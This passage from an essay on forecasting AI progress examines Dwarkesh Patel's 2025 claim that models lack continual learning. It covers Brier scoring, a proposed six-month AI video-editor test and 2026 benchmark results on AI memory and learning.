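One person, Christof Koch, did concede that night. Koch, who favours Tononi's theory, had bet the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998 that scientists would discover how the brain produces consciousness within 25 years. They hadn't, so Koch handed over the wine he had wagered. Admitting that his field had been slow was easier than admitting that the theory he favoured was wrong, but the deadline also left him little to argue about.

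Kahneman thought adversarial collaborations could be worthwhile even if the opponents never changed their minds, because other people might. Lau doubted that this one had affected the theories. Still, its results challenged both sides, which was an improvement. A survey of more than 400 published consciousness experiments found that a study's design alone largely predicted which theory it would support.

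The team also found that their agreed predictions were too vague. Alex Lepauvre, one of the researchers, said on the podcast *Brain Inspired* that they kept finding missing details when they tried to analyse the data, and had to go back to the theorists for approval (Middlebrooks, 2025). A critic and an optimist could find many such gaps in their own rules by trying them on today's AI first. They should also avoid tying the test to particular models, because AI models are out of date within months and this collaboration took seven years to publish its first experiment.

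Ferrante and colleagues wanted a formal way to combine conflicting results. A later collaboration, described in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, will compare theories by how probable the results were under each theory's registered predictions. AI forecasters can use a simpler method.

### How to score a forecast

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the critic gives AI a 20% chance of running the helpline by the end of 2029 and an optimist gives it 80%. If it happens, their penalties are

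critic: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64

optimist: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

If it doesn't happen, the penalties are the other way round. Anyone who says 50% gets 0.25 either way.

Forecasters do best under this rule by stating the probability they believe. If the critic believes the chance is 20% and says so, she expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she says 0% to sound bolder, her expected penalty rises to 0.20, because she has a 20% chance of a penalty of 1.

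One event doesn't prove much, since things with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Suppose the critic gives each of ten outcomes a 20% chance, the optimist gives each an 80% chance, and three of the ten happen. The critic's average penalty is (3 × 0.64 + 7 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.22 and the optimist's is 0.46. The critic clearly did better than the optimist, but only slightly better than someone who said 50% every time. Even ten outcomes may be weak evidence if they all depended on the same breakthrough.

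### Why "missing" doesn't mean "far away"

The critic might be right that AI lacks causal reasoning and that current methods won't provide it, but wrong about how long AI will take to gain it. Alexander makes this point when he asks how new the next paradigm would have to be. He argues that AGI will probably still use neural networks, and perhaps deep learning, the modern way of training large ones, which he dates to 2010. Even if researchers need an advance as big as deep learning, he estimates a 25% chance of one within about five years, using Lindy's Law as a rule of thumb for waiting times.

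He also expects companies to adopt a new paradigm quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. While scaling still works, they have little reason to risk money on alternatives. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have. This is the weakest part of his argument, because he gives no evidence that any of those proposals would work, and a new method might need different hardware.

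But his main point survives even with a less generous estimate. Suppose the critic is 90% sure that current methods will never supply causal reasoning, and assumes that if they can, they will do it within five years. If she accepts Alexander's 25%, and any new paradigm would supply the ability, the chance that AI gains it within five years is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 ≈ 0.33,

or 33%. If only half of possible new paradigms would supply it, the chance is still 21%. She can therefore be almost certain about the method while leaving a substantial chance that AI will have the ability soon.

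So she should make two forecasts, perhaps 20% for success by any method and 10% for success by current methods. She also has to define "current methods", for example as a transformer trained on text and then with reinforcement learning. Otherwise she and the optimist could disagree about whether a successful system was a new paradigm or more scaling.

With these distinctions in place, the two sides can write their concessions.

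| Result by the deadline | The critic admits | The optimist admits |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds the hidden faults and runs the helpline, using current methods | She was wrong about the method and the delay | Nothing |
| AI does both, using a new method | She was wrong about the delay | Current methods had not been enough |
| AI runs the helpline but can't find the hidden faults | The job doesn't need the ability | AI still lacks the ability |
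| AI finds the hidden faults but can't run the helpline | She can no longer blame the missing ability | The job needs something else as well |
| AI does neither | Nothing | AI still lacks the ability |

AI failing at both would support the critic less than it seems to. It wouldn't show that the helpline needs causal reasoning, because AI might fail for unrelated reasons, such as being unable to follow a shaky video.

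### What if companies train for the test?

Once the critic publishes her claim, companies can train AI to prove her wrong. She can publish the rules and keep the machines secret until the test, but testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to that company's computers. The judge should therefore use each machine only once and build new ones for later attempts.

Training is less of a problem for the helpline, because an AI that learned to run one from millions of repair calls can still run one. The critic might reply that it has learned about appliances and not about causes in general. That could be true, but she should prepare for it by adding a second field that nobody can train for specifically. The judge could seal a list of 50 kinds of problem, such as working out why a greenhouse's tomatoes keep dying, and draw one after the deadline. If the AI diagnoses washing machines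 very well but can't help with the tomatoes, the critic will have good evidence that the company trained for the test.

### Is intelligence too open-ended for this?

Some critics will say that nobody can list in advance everything intelligence involves. The history of AI partly supports them. The Winograd organisers wrote their test carefully and in good faith, but later concluded that it had not measured what they cared about.

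A critic who knows enough to say that AI needs causal reasoning should be able to name something AI can't do without it. She doesn't have to define intelligence to do this. If she can't name anything, her claim gives no reason to expect AGI later rather than sooner.

Someone may also suspect, as Patel does, that AI lacks several things nobody has thought of yet. This is reasonable, but it isn't a missing-ingredient claim because it doesn't name an ingredient. He can still forecast an outcome, such as the year AI will be able to do most office jobs. He could specify the test procedure in advance without choosing the tasks. For example, on the deadline, a judge could draw 20 occupations at random from a government list and check whether AI can do them.

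The critic can also revise her test partway through, as the consciousness researchers did when they amended their plan before the final analysis. She would publish the new version with its own date and probability, and the old forecast would still be scored. If AI is running the helpline by the end of 2029, her old forecast scores 0.64 regardless of the revision.

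## Did the 2025 claim about continual learning meet that standard?

By June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce his show. He wanted language models to tidy up transcripts, find clips worth posting and help him write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, even though short tasks that start and end with text should suit a language model. In an essay that month, Patel (2025) blamed the models' inability to improve with practice. He wrote that a model might start out better than the average person, but "You're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box."

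Patel compared teaching a language model by repeatedly rewriting its prompts to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A child normally learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. In his analogy, the teacher sends each pupil away after one mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has never held a saxophone. Patel thought nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

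The comparison works best for skills that are hard to put into words. Instructions can't train a music pupil's lips, but a model can follow a podcaster's written instruction to "cut the small talk before the first question". The blogger Zvi added in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that an AI's teacher has advantages no music teacher has, such as starting again with exactly the same pupil, in the same state of mind, as often as she likes.

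Patel had seen models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph and told the model what was wrong, its next suggestions were good, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. The coding tool Claude Code summarises long sessions so that it can carry on, but Patel found that it often undid improvements they had worked out together because the summary left out the reasons for them. Zvi suggested giving the model a collection of examples from earlier sessions and recording the reason for each improvement in a code comment. Patel's essay doesn't mention trying either. His experience shows that the tools didn't learn by themselves, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could teach them.

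### What Patel was willing to bet

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told Patel that AI would probably automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stopped, because companies could collect enough data on each task. Patel disagreed and estimated that if progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He thought AI would do many separate tasks fairly well but couldn't work as an employee without building up knowledge of the firm.

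He also gave two dates at which he would accept an even bet. By 2028, AI would do his small business's taxes, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. By 2032, it would learn any white-collar job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would.

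The tax bet doesn't test the claim about continual learning, since the whole job takes a week and an AI could do it perfectly yet know no more about the business the following year. Patel chose 2028 because an AI has to work for hours before anyone can tell whether it did the taxes correctly, which slows down training, and because there is little data showing how people use computers. Zvi replied that the job breaks down into small steps that are easy to check.

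The learning bet rests on a missing-ingredient claim. Patel thought that models lacked continual learning and needed it to do whole jobs. He saw "no obvious way" to add it to current models and thought it would probably take about seven years. But he was far more optimistic than most people who make such claims. Copies of an AI that learned on the job could pool what they learned, so he thought one model might soon know how to do every job in the economy.

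### Which parts did other people dispute?

Few people disputed that AI models lacked continual learning. In August 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's new model GPT-5 fell short of AGI partly because it doesn't learn continuously after release, according to Windows Central. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis listed continual learning among several gaps, along with long-term memory, planning and learning from a few examples. He thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs and gave it a 50% chance within the decade (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

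The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepted much of Patel's essay but thought the gap was a matter of degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He thought AI does this less well because it is worse at judging its own work, especially when it is also optimizing for a good verdict, and because it learns less from each experience (it has worse sample efficiency). He expected AI to keep improving at both.

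The date depends on whether the gap is one of degree. Suppose a human editor needs one correction to learn that a host dislikes long jokes, while an AI needs 200. If that number halves every year, the AI will need about six corrections after five years, without anyone inventing a new kind of learning. If the AI cannot learn from corrections at all, there is no such trend to extend.

Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most jobs. AI programmers at the time did worse than people who had only three hours for a task, so months of experience couldn't explain the difference. He expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best people, partly because of the amount of computation involved. He estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and that AI companies would soon use 10²⁷, or about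 3,300 lifetimes' worth, to train one model. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person from that much computation would quickly become vastly superhuman.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer early that year and then speed up AI research, so an advance that might otherwise arrive in 2032 would come within months. The scenario describes a gradual change, in which a company retrains its AI on recent work every week and later every day.

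Patel objected to this kind of argument in his December 2025 essay. He found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people had failed to solve for most of a century, and compared the idea to the old joke about losing money on every sale but making it up in volume. But inventors often build machines that do things the inventors can't do themselves. Patel's objection works only if AI research requires learning on the job. If it does, Kokotajlo's forecast assumes the ability it is meant to explain. If AI can do the research with good notes and what it already knows, it could still solve the problem.

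### Why Anthropic expected a quick solution

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Patel on the Big Technology Podcast (2025) in July. He first denied that AI needs continual learning to change the economy. He said that ten million Nobel laureates who could absorb nothing new would still make many discoveries in biology. But they would have trouble building on one another's results unless everything relevant fitted into their short-term memory.

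Amodei then argued that the problem was probably easier than it looked. Two years earlier, reasoning had seemed like a fundamental obstacle, until developers trained models with reinforcement learning and let them write out their reasoning. That is one encouraging precedent, and he chose it after it had succeeded. He also said nothing prevented companies from extending the context window to 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime.

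On the Dwarkesh Podcast (2026) in February 2026, Patel asked Amodei when Patel would have no preference between a human editor and an AI editor if each had worked with him for six months. Amodei's hunch was roughly 50/50 that this would take one to three years, and he was at least 95% sure it would happen within ten. He imagined the AI studying Patel's earlier interviews, the history of his edits and the audience's reactions, and asking Patel questions. Separately, he saw a "good chance" that companies would solve continual learning within a year or two.

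Patel suggested that AI had advanced quickly in programming because a codebase already contains most of what a programmer needs to remember. Amodei thought this supported his own view, because a model that can read the code in minutes has learned from its context window what a new employee might take six months to learn. Both could be right, because how much a model can learn this way depends on how much of a job people write down. For example, a model could study the record of an editor's past cuts, but there may be no record of why the producer rejected a cut.

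Amodei's plan depends heavily on longer windows or good summaries. Six months contain about 125 working days, so a window of one million tokens has room for 8,000 tokens a day. That is about 6,000 words, or roughly 40 minutes of conversation. The 100-million-word window he described would allow 800,000 words a day, more than anyone could say. Patel pointed out that models often get worse at using a window as it fills up. Amodei blamed this partly on companies training models on shorter texts than the models later have to read, and called it an engineering problem.

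His colleague Sholto Douglas made a bolder prediction, quoted in Transformer, that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way".

### Why others expected to need something new

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He argued that the term AGI misleads people into imagining a finished mind that can already do every job, whereas humans start out knowing very little and rely on continual learning. He would rather build a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who could go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He expected current methods to improve for a while and then peter out, and thought a system that learns as well as a person was five to 20 years away.

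Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the strongest case that a longer context window can't give current models continual learning. He proposed training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicted that it would fail difficult questions whose answers weren't in the books. A model processes its context window through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a token. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices, and Byrnes thought the model would have to work through too many such steps in a single pass. By contrast, a student's brain changes as she studies, so next week she can start from what she understood this week.

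Another participant replied that a reasoning model can write down a good explanation of matrices, read it back and use it to work out the next idea. Byrnes answered that the explanation is just another page of the textbook, which the model again has to understand from scratch. Nobody had run the experiment, but it would be a good test because Byrnes and his opponents expect different results. Even if he is right, many jobs may not require employees to master a new branch of mathematics. A video editor, for example, mostly has to learn how one client wants familiar techniques used.

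Google's researchers had begun changing the models themselves. Transformer describes two of their designs. Titans adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when it encounters something surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly, so that new learning doesn't erase old learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought Nested Learning probably just made a model forget a little less. He wanted an AI that could gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was facing. In its tests of Nested Learning, Google hadn't checked whether it could pick up new skills in real settings.

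### Do the weights have to change?

People in this debate use "continual learning" in two ways. Some mean any lasting improvement from experience. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Others, including Byrnes and Transformer, require the model's weights to change. According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), the field now largely treats the problem as managing what is in the context window, which leaves the weights unchanged.

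The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* defends the wider meaning by comparing AI to aeroplanes, as McDermott and Hofstadter had done for chess. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so perhaps long context windows and good retrieval of old notes will be enough, even if the model itself stays frozen. This is reasonable for a client who only wants good videos, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an AI could absorb ideas as unfamiliar as linear algebra was to Byrnes's imaginary model.

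Patel never said which meaning his 2032 bet used. When he discussed the difficulty, he wrote about changing how the models work. But in his video editor example, he mentions only what the AI should understand after six months. He also described a long rolling summary as a possible "easy solution" and rejected it because he expected it to be brittle, which suggests it would have counted if it had worked. If so, an optimist could win the bet with an AI that has frozen weights and excellent notes.

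A small prediction market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, shows how much the wording matters. At one point it gave a 39% chance. Its rules required models to get better at learning from context, which can happen without changing their weights, but the improvement had to come from a major new idea rather than more scaling. Nathan Lambert expected scaling alone to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Even if that had happened by the deadline, the market could still have resolved as "no".

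### Is a shift fair if the critic announces it first?

In December 2025 Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would be real progress. He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which researchers were still improving. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He expected significant progress on the problem by 2030, and AI revenues of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But he thought other gaps, which he could not yet name, would still keep AI from doing all knowledge work.

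Patel is more honest than a critic who adds a new requirement only after a machine meets the old one, because he announced this early. In June he already expected a "broken early version" to come first, so he didn't invent the difference between partial and human-level learning later to explain away a product launch. His forecast can also be tested, because it would be wrong if AI automated all knowledge work by 2030 or if companies made no progress on continual learning.

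But announcing the shift in advance doesn't make it a test of the original claim. Suppose a doctor blames a patient's tiredness on low iron and adds that, after treatment, some other problem will probably keep her tired. If she takes iron and stays tired, that fits the doctor's prediction, but it also fits the view that iron had nothing to do with it. Similarly, if AI learns much better in 2030 and people still do most office work, that will fit both Patel's forecast and Greenblatt's view that something else was holding AI back in most tasks.

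Patel could also explain such a result by saying either that AI hasn't reached human-level learning yet, or that it has and needs something more. The first explanation would protect his June claim that people are useful at work mainly because they can learn, while the second would weaken it. To make the shift fair, he would have to say beforehand how well AI must learn before he stops blaming a lack of continual learning. He could do that without knowing what the other gaps are.

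### How the claims compare with the standard

The table applies the standard to the main forecasts. "Workarounds" means notes, long context windows and similar aids.

| Claim | What someone could observe | Do workarounds count? | Date and probability | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025: small-firm taxes | Work as good as a competent manager's | Not stated | 50% by 2028 | How many mistakes AI may make |
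| Patel, June 2025: learning a job | An AI editor that knows the show as well as a human does after six months | Probably, but not stated | 50% by 2032 | "Any white collar work" is much broader than the example |
| Patel, June 2025: if progress stopped | Under 25% of white-collar employment lost | Existing ones only | None | Progress didn't stop |
| Greenblatt: AI automates AI research before it matches the best human learners | Which happens first | Not stated | "Probably", no date | No measure of either event |
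| Kokotajlo: continual learning | The same outcome as Patel's learning bet | Not stated | 50% by the end of 2028 | Shares the gaps in Patel's bet |
| Amodei, July 2025: easier than it seems | Nothing specific | Yes | None | No result could refute it |
| Amodei, February 2026: AI video editor | Patel has no preference for the human | Yes | About 50% by early 2029 | Patel would judge, knowing which editor is which |
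| Douglas: solved in 2026 | Nothing specific | Not stated | 2026, no probability | Who has to be satisfied |
| Sutskever: learns as well as a person | Human-level learning | Not stated | About 2030 to 2045, no probability | No task or measure |
| Byrnes: textbooks in the window won't be enough | Wrong answers to hard questions | No | Confident, no date | No agreed questions |
| Patel, December 2025: a product called continual learning | A release with that name | Yes | "Probably" in 2026 | A company can meet it by choosing a name |
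| Patel, December 2025: more gaps by 2030 | AI earns hundreds of billions, but people still do some knowledge work | Not stated | 2030, no probability | The gaps have no names |

Patel's bet on continual learning meets about half of the standard. He described the ability by what it would let AI do, compared it with a human, and gave a date and a probability. He didn't settle whether workarounds count, set a budget, choose a judge, plan any hidden tests or say what he would concede. Zvi was inclined to bet that both of Patel's dates were too late, but noted that the two of them would first need to work out the details for the 2032 date. Nobody else in the table named an independent judge or wrote down concessions either.

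Even odds cause another problem. Under the Brier score, a 50% forecast gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, so neither Patel nor Kokotajlo can do well or badly on his own date. They can be compared if both give a probability for the same date. Patel gave none for the end of 2028, but suppose he thought success equally likely in each remaining year, provided that it hadn't happened yet. From mid-2025, even odds by the end of 2032 would then imply

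1 − 0.5^(3.5/7.5) ≈ 0.28,

or a 28% chance by the end of 2028. If AI succeeds by then, Patel's penalty will be 0.52 and Kokotajlo's 0.25. If it doesn't, Patel's will be 0.08 and Kokotajlo's will again be 0.25. People could therefore begin to score the disagreement four years before Patel's own date.

### A six-month test for an AI video editor

Researchers usually test how well a model performs, not how much it learns. scychan (2025) pointed out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, has called for benchmarks that measure learning. Patel's video editor could be the basis for such a benchmark.

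Suppose a podcast hires a human editor who has never worked on it, and gives the same job to an AI. Both get the show's archive on the first day, then the same footage and the same amount of feedback for six months. The AI may save notes, fill a long context window or update its weights. As a control, a second copy of the AI does the same work, but somebody resets it to its first-day state every night, so it starts each morning with the archive and no memory of the job.

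Everyone edits a set of secret episodes on the first day and again after six months, without feedback. The show's producer scores each edit out of 100 without knowing who made it. Here is one possible result.

| Editor | First day | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 80 |
| AI that keeps what it learns | 65 | 85 |
| AI reset every night | 65 | 75 |

The AI that kept its memories improved by 20 points, but the reset copy also improved by 10. Perhaps the company released a better model in the fourth month and both copies received it. Experience therefore explains only the other 10 points. To check that the secret episodes hadn't become easier, the podcast could ask a newly hired human to edit the final set. If she scores 50, the first human improved by 30 points through learning.

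In this example the AI is the better editor but has learned only a third as much as the human. The producer might happily keep the AI, which would meet the standard in Patel's question to Amodei. But the AI wouldn't have learned "as quickly as a human", which Patel's 2032 bet also requires. Before the test began, Patel would have to choose whether to judge the editors by their final score or their improvement. If he chose improvement, the scoring would have to leave them plenty of room to improve, since an editor who starts at 95 out of 100 can gain only five points.

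The shape of the curve would help explain a success or a failure. If Amodei is right about how much an AI can get from the archive, the AI should start near the level the human reaches after six months, and the reset copy should do almost as well as the other copy. Patel's June essay implies that the performance of both AI copies will stay roughly flat while the human overtakes them. An AI like Sutskever's 15-year-old should start low and improve fast, leaving the reset copy far behind.

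A third copy could show whether the weights need to change. It would also lose its memory every night, but each morning it would receive a complete record of the footage, edits and feedback so far. If it matched the AI that kept everything, changing the weights would have added nothing for this job. If it did much worse, the other AI must have gained something a frozen model couldn't get from the record, at least in one morning.

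Halfway through, the producer should change one of her preferences, such as whether to put music under the introduction. Asawa's talk covers this problem, known as concept drift. A good employee drops the old habit, but an AI that relies on notes may keep following the ones from January. The final episodes should also include some problems from the first month, to test for catastrophic forgetting.

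One podcast wouldn't be enough, because some editors suit some producers better than others. Suppose human editors gain 30 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 between shows. A single show's result could easily be anywhere from zero to 60. With 20 shows, the average would usually fall within about seven points of the true figure. The producers should also have no stake in the argument, which rules out Patel.

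Before the test, Patel and an optimist could agree on what each result would mean. If, before the end of 2032, the AI that kept its memories learned as much as the humans did, Patel's date would look too late. If its weights had stayed frozen, he would also have been wrong about prompts and summaries. If the reset copy did the job as well as an experienced human, this job wouldn't need continual learning. If an AI learned as fast as people but still edited badly, Patel could say something else was missing, but could no longer blame the bad editing on a lack of continual learning.

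Even a clear success would cover only video editing, while Patel's bet covers any white-collar job. A judge could repeat the test in ten more occupations, drawn at random after the AI companies had submitted their systems. Some should be jobs in which people write little down.

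## How had the continual learning claim fared by December 2026?

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel complained that a language model lost whatever he had taught it as soon as a session ended. By December 2026, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex both carried notes from one session to the next. It is harder to establish whether the notes make them better at a job, and most of the evidence dates from 2026.

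### Notes, summaries and longer windows

When ChatGPT first gained a memory in April 2024, it wrote a note only if the user gave it a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. These notes went stale, so months later it might still treat the trip as a plan. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes their replacement, a background process that reads past conversations and writes a summary of what matters about the user. OpenAI introduced an early version in April 2025 and a much stronger one in 2026, which also updates the summary as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. Users can read and correct the summary. The model uses it in later conversations, but the model's weights don't change.

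OpenAI tests whether the system recalls facts about users, follows their preferences and keeps track of the date. For example, a diver who asks which flash equipment to buy gets advice for the camera she already owns. This saves her from describing the camera again, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's hundredth answer about underwater photography is better than its first. A new human assistant with good notes on every client could pass the same tests on her first morning.

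Coding tools keep similar notes in files. Reece (2026), a software developer, reported in September that Codex had built up 7 megabytes of them. That is roughly 1.75 million tokens, at about four characters per token. A model with a one-million-token context window can't read them all at once, so it has to choose which files to open, and it can't use the lessons in the others.

Longer windows would help, but they take up a lot of computer memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token it reads so that it doesn't have to process the text again. In a footnote to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel puts this at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024. A million tokens would therefore take 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights. The window of 100 million words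 that Dario Amodei once described would take about 43 terabytes for a single user. Researchers have found ways to compress this store, so the figures aren't a fixed limit, but they show why companies can't simply keep everything.

### Does experience make AI better at the work?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) used the same control as in the video editor example, running each AI system once with its memories and once starting afresh on every problem. In one task, the AI answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, which lists prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. It can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores more for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes and some tables get new names, so the AI has to discard part of what it has learned. Other tasks include predicting sales,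 playing poker and working out which radio channels are in use.

To compare systems, they divide the improvement that came from memory by the improvement that was possible:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

In the earlier example, the AI editor scored 85 with its memories and a copy without them scored 75, so the AI gained 10 of a possible 25 points, or 40%. The human editor scored 80 and a new hire scored 50, so the human gained 30 of a possible 50 points, or 60%. On this measure the AI learned two thirds as much as the human, although it improved by only a third as many points. Anyone who bets on how much an AI will learn should therefore agree on the formula first.

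The table shows some of the results, averaged over six tasks.

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation stays in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites as it works | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
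| Mem0, which saves memories and retrieves relevant ones | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole conversation stays in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites as it works | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The best system used the simplest method, keeping everything in context, and got about a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. That is true of the notepads and ACE in the table, but Mem0 did as well as plain context with the same model and at the same cost.

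Results varied widely around the averages. Claude Code gained 65% on predicting sales, but no system found the pattern behind a set of epidemiological studies. A common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it after feedback contradicted it, which would worry a manager more than forgetfulness.

These results count against Patel's 2025 remark that users are stuck with the abilities a model has out of the box. But the 25% compares the AI's score with a perfect score, not a person's. Even a perfect learner would fall short of 100%, because it couldn't know an unfamiliar database before the first question. The tasks also consist of tens of problems rather than months of work, and the models tested are older than the leading models in November.

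*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests AI on something closer to a job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments on work such as maintaining the design of a computer chip, with later assignments building on earlier ones. The AI has to pass each assignment to reach the next. Its weights stay frozen, but it can keep notes throughout as it works through all 120 series in order. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments with one retry after feedback.

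That percentage mostly measures how well Opus 5 does the work. It passed the first assignment in 103 series, the second in 68, the third in 47, the fourth in 40 and the fifth in 28. These counts can't rise, because a failed assignment ends the series. Of the series still running at each stage, it passed the second assignment in 66%, the third in 69%, the fourth in 85% and the fifth in 70%. So it didn't clearly get worse as the work built up, though the series that lasted may have been the easier ones. Measuring learning from one series to the next would require repeating the exam with the notes wiped before each series. The exam's creators describe this comparison but leave it as a separate experiment.

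They did compare two harnesses with the same six models. The models passed an average of 28% of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 17% in OpenClaw. The software around a model can therefore make a large difference, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of better memory from that of better tools.

Other researchers are extending such tests to newer models and different kinds of work. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tracks eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra, over repeated episodes of unfamiliar games. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether agents that carry out a series of machine-learning projects start the later ones better and explore them differently.

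### Can experience change the weights?

Google's Nested Learning design does change some weights during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports a test in which a model learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The standard version forgot much of the first language when it learned the second. A version with layers that update at three different speeds kept almost all of it. This is good evidence that the idea works on a small scale. The tested model had about 8 billion weights, and the largest model Google trained from scratch with this design had 1.3 billion.

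Cost is another obstacle, because a company saves money by running one set of weights for many users at once and loses much of that saving if each customer's weights are different. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, avoids the problem by training one shared model for all its users. According to Patel, Cursor's feature for predicting a programmer's next edit learns from more than 400 million requests a day. This counts as continual learning even under a definition that requires the weights to change. But the model learns what programmers in general want, from far more examples than any single employer could supply.

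In September, Patel (2026) discussed the harder case with three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese report on the conversation, says Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, found that a model starts to lose its general abilities after a developer makes several hundred small updates for one firm. Reinforcement learning does less damage, but it also adds little new knowledge.

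O'Neill's warning seems to conflict with *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, which argues that large pretrained models forget far less than the small networks researchers used to study. Both could be right. If each update destroyed only 0.1% of an ability and the losses compounded, 500 updates would destroy 39% of it.

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, the public evidence is against that prediction. Models learn something from experience, but the best measured gain is modest, and repeated updates for one client still cause forgetting. Douglas didn't specify who had to be satisfied, so he could reply that people like Reece are.

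### Why Patel wanted experience back in the weights

In his June 2026 essay, Patel disputed the optimists' best argument, that six months of work might fit in a context window. He replied that people get better at a job by keeping a few insights, not by remembering every day in full, and that this compression helps them generalise. He also thought companies were wasting their most valuable data, because a model is used in real organisations and makes real mistakes only after its release. He compared the model to a brilliant graduate student who is never allowed to take an internship.

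Models learn quickly from their context window but very slowly when training changes their weights. Patel estimates that training is about a millionth as efficient as human learning. A person can learn a lot from a week with one client, but that week provides far too little data for ordinary training.

His preferred solution is on-policy self-distillation. Suppose an AI has edited a podcast all week and still has the producer's comments in its context window. A fresh copy attempts the same work without the comments. At each step, training adjusts the fresh copy's weights so that its choices become more like those the copy with the comments would have made. The fresh copy learns to cut the small talk without memorising the producer's request to do so. Nobody needs to score the finished edit, because the copy with the comments acts as the teacher.

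This only works if the experienced copy has learned the right lessons, and the Continual Learning Bench results suggest that it often hasn't. If it has wrongly decided that the producer hates music, distillation will make the mistake permanent. O'Neill also said that on-policy distillation, among other methods, causes forgetting after hundreds of updates.

In Patel's other idea, which he calls dreaming, the AI would build a simulation of a client's work, practise in it and train its weights on the results. This is unrelated to OpenAI's feature of the same name. He cites EfficientZero, a program that would probably beat a human novice after each had spent two hours on a new Atari game. It learns this quickly because it plays many imagined games for every real move.

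Rich Sutton would expect dreaming to disappoint. He and Khurram Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab, told the Sequoia Capital podcast that synthetic data is "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. Patel agrees that the world is much harder to simulate than a board game. But an AI editor would only have to simulate one producer's reactions, and it is unclear whether it could do that well enough.

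Patel imagined that by the end of 2027 an AI might work with someone for a week and then, if the person approved, have the lessons trained into its weights. He gave no probability. In June 2025 he had seen "no obvious way" to do this, but he now saw many ideas that ought to work.

He also insisted that an AI can't build up new skills by passing itself notes. His 2025 bet had left open whether notes would count, but it is fairer to read this as a prediction that notes will fail than as a late change to the terms. If an AI with frozen weights and good notes learns to edit as well as a person, it will have met his 2032 target, and he will have been wrong about notes. He would be moving the goalposts only if he then refused to count it.

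### Why Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030

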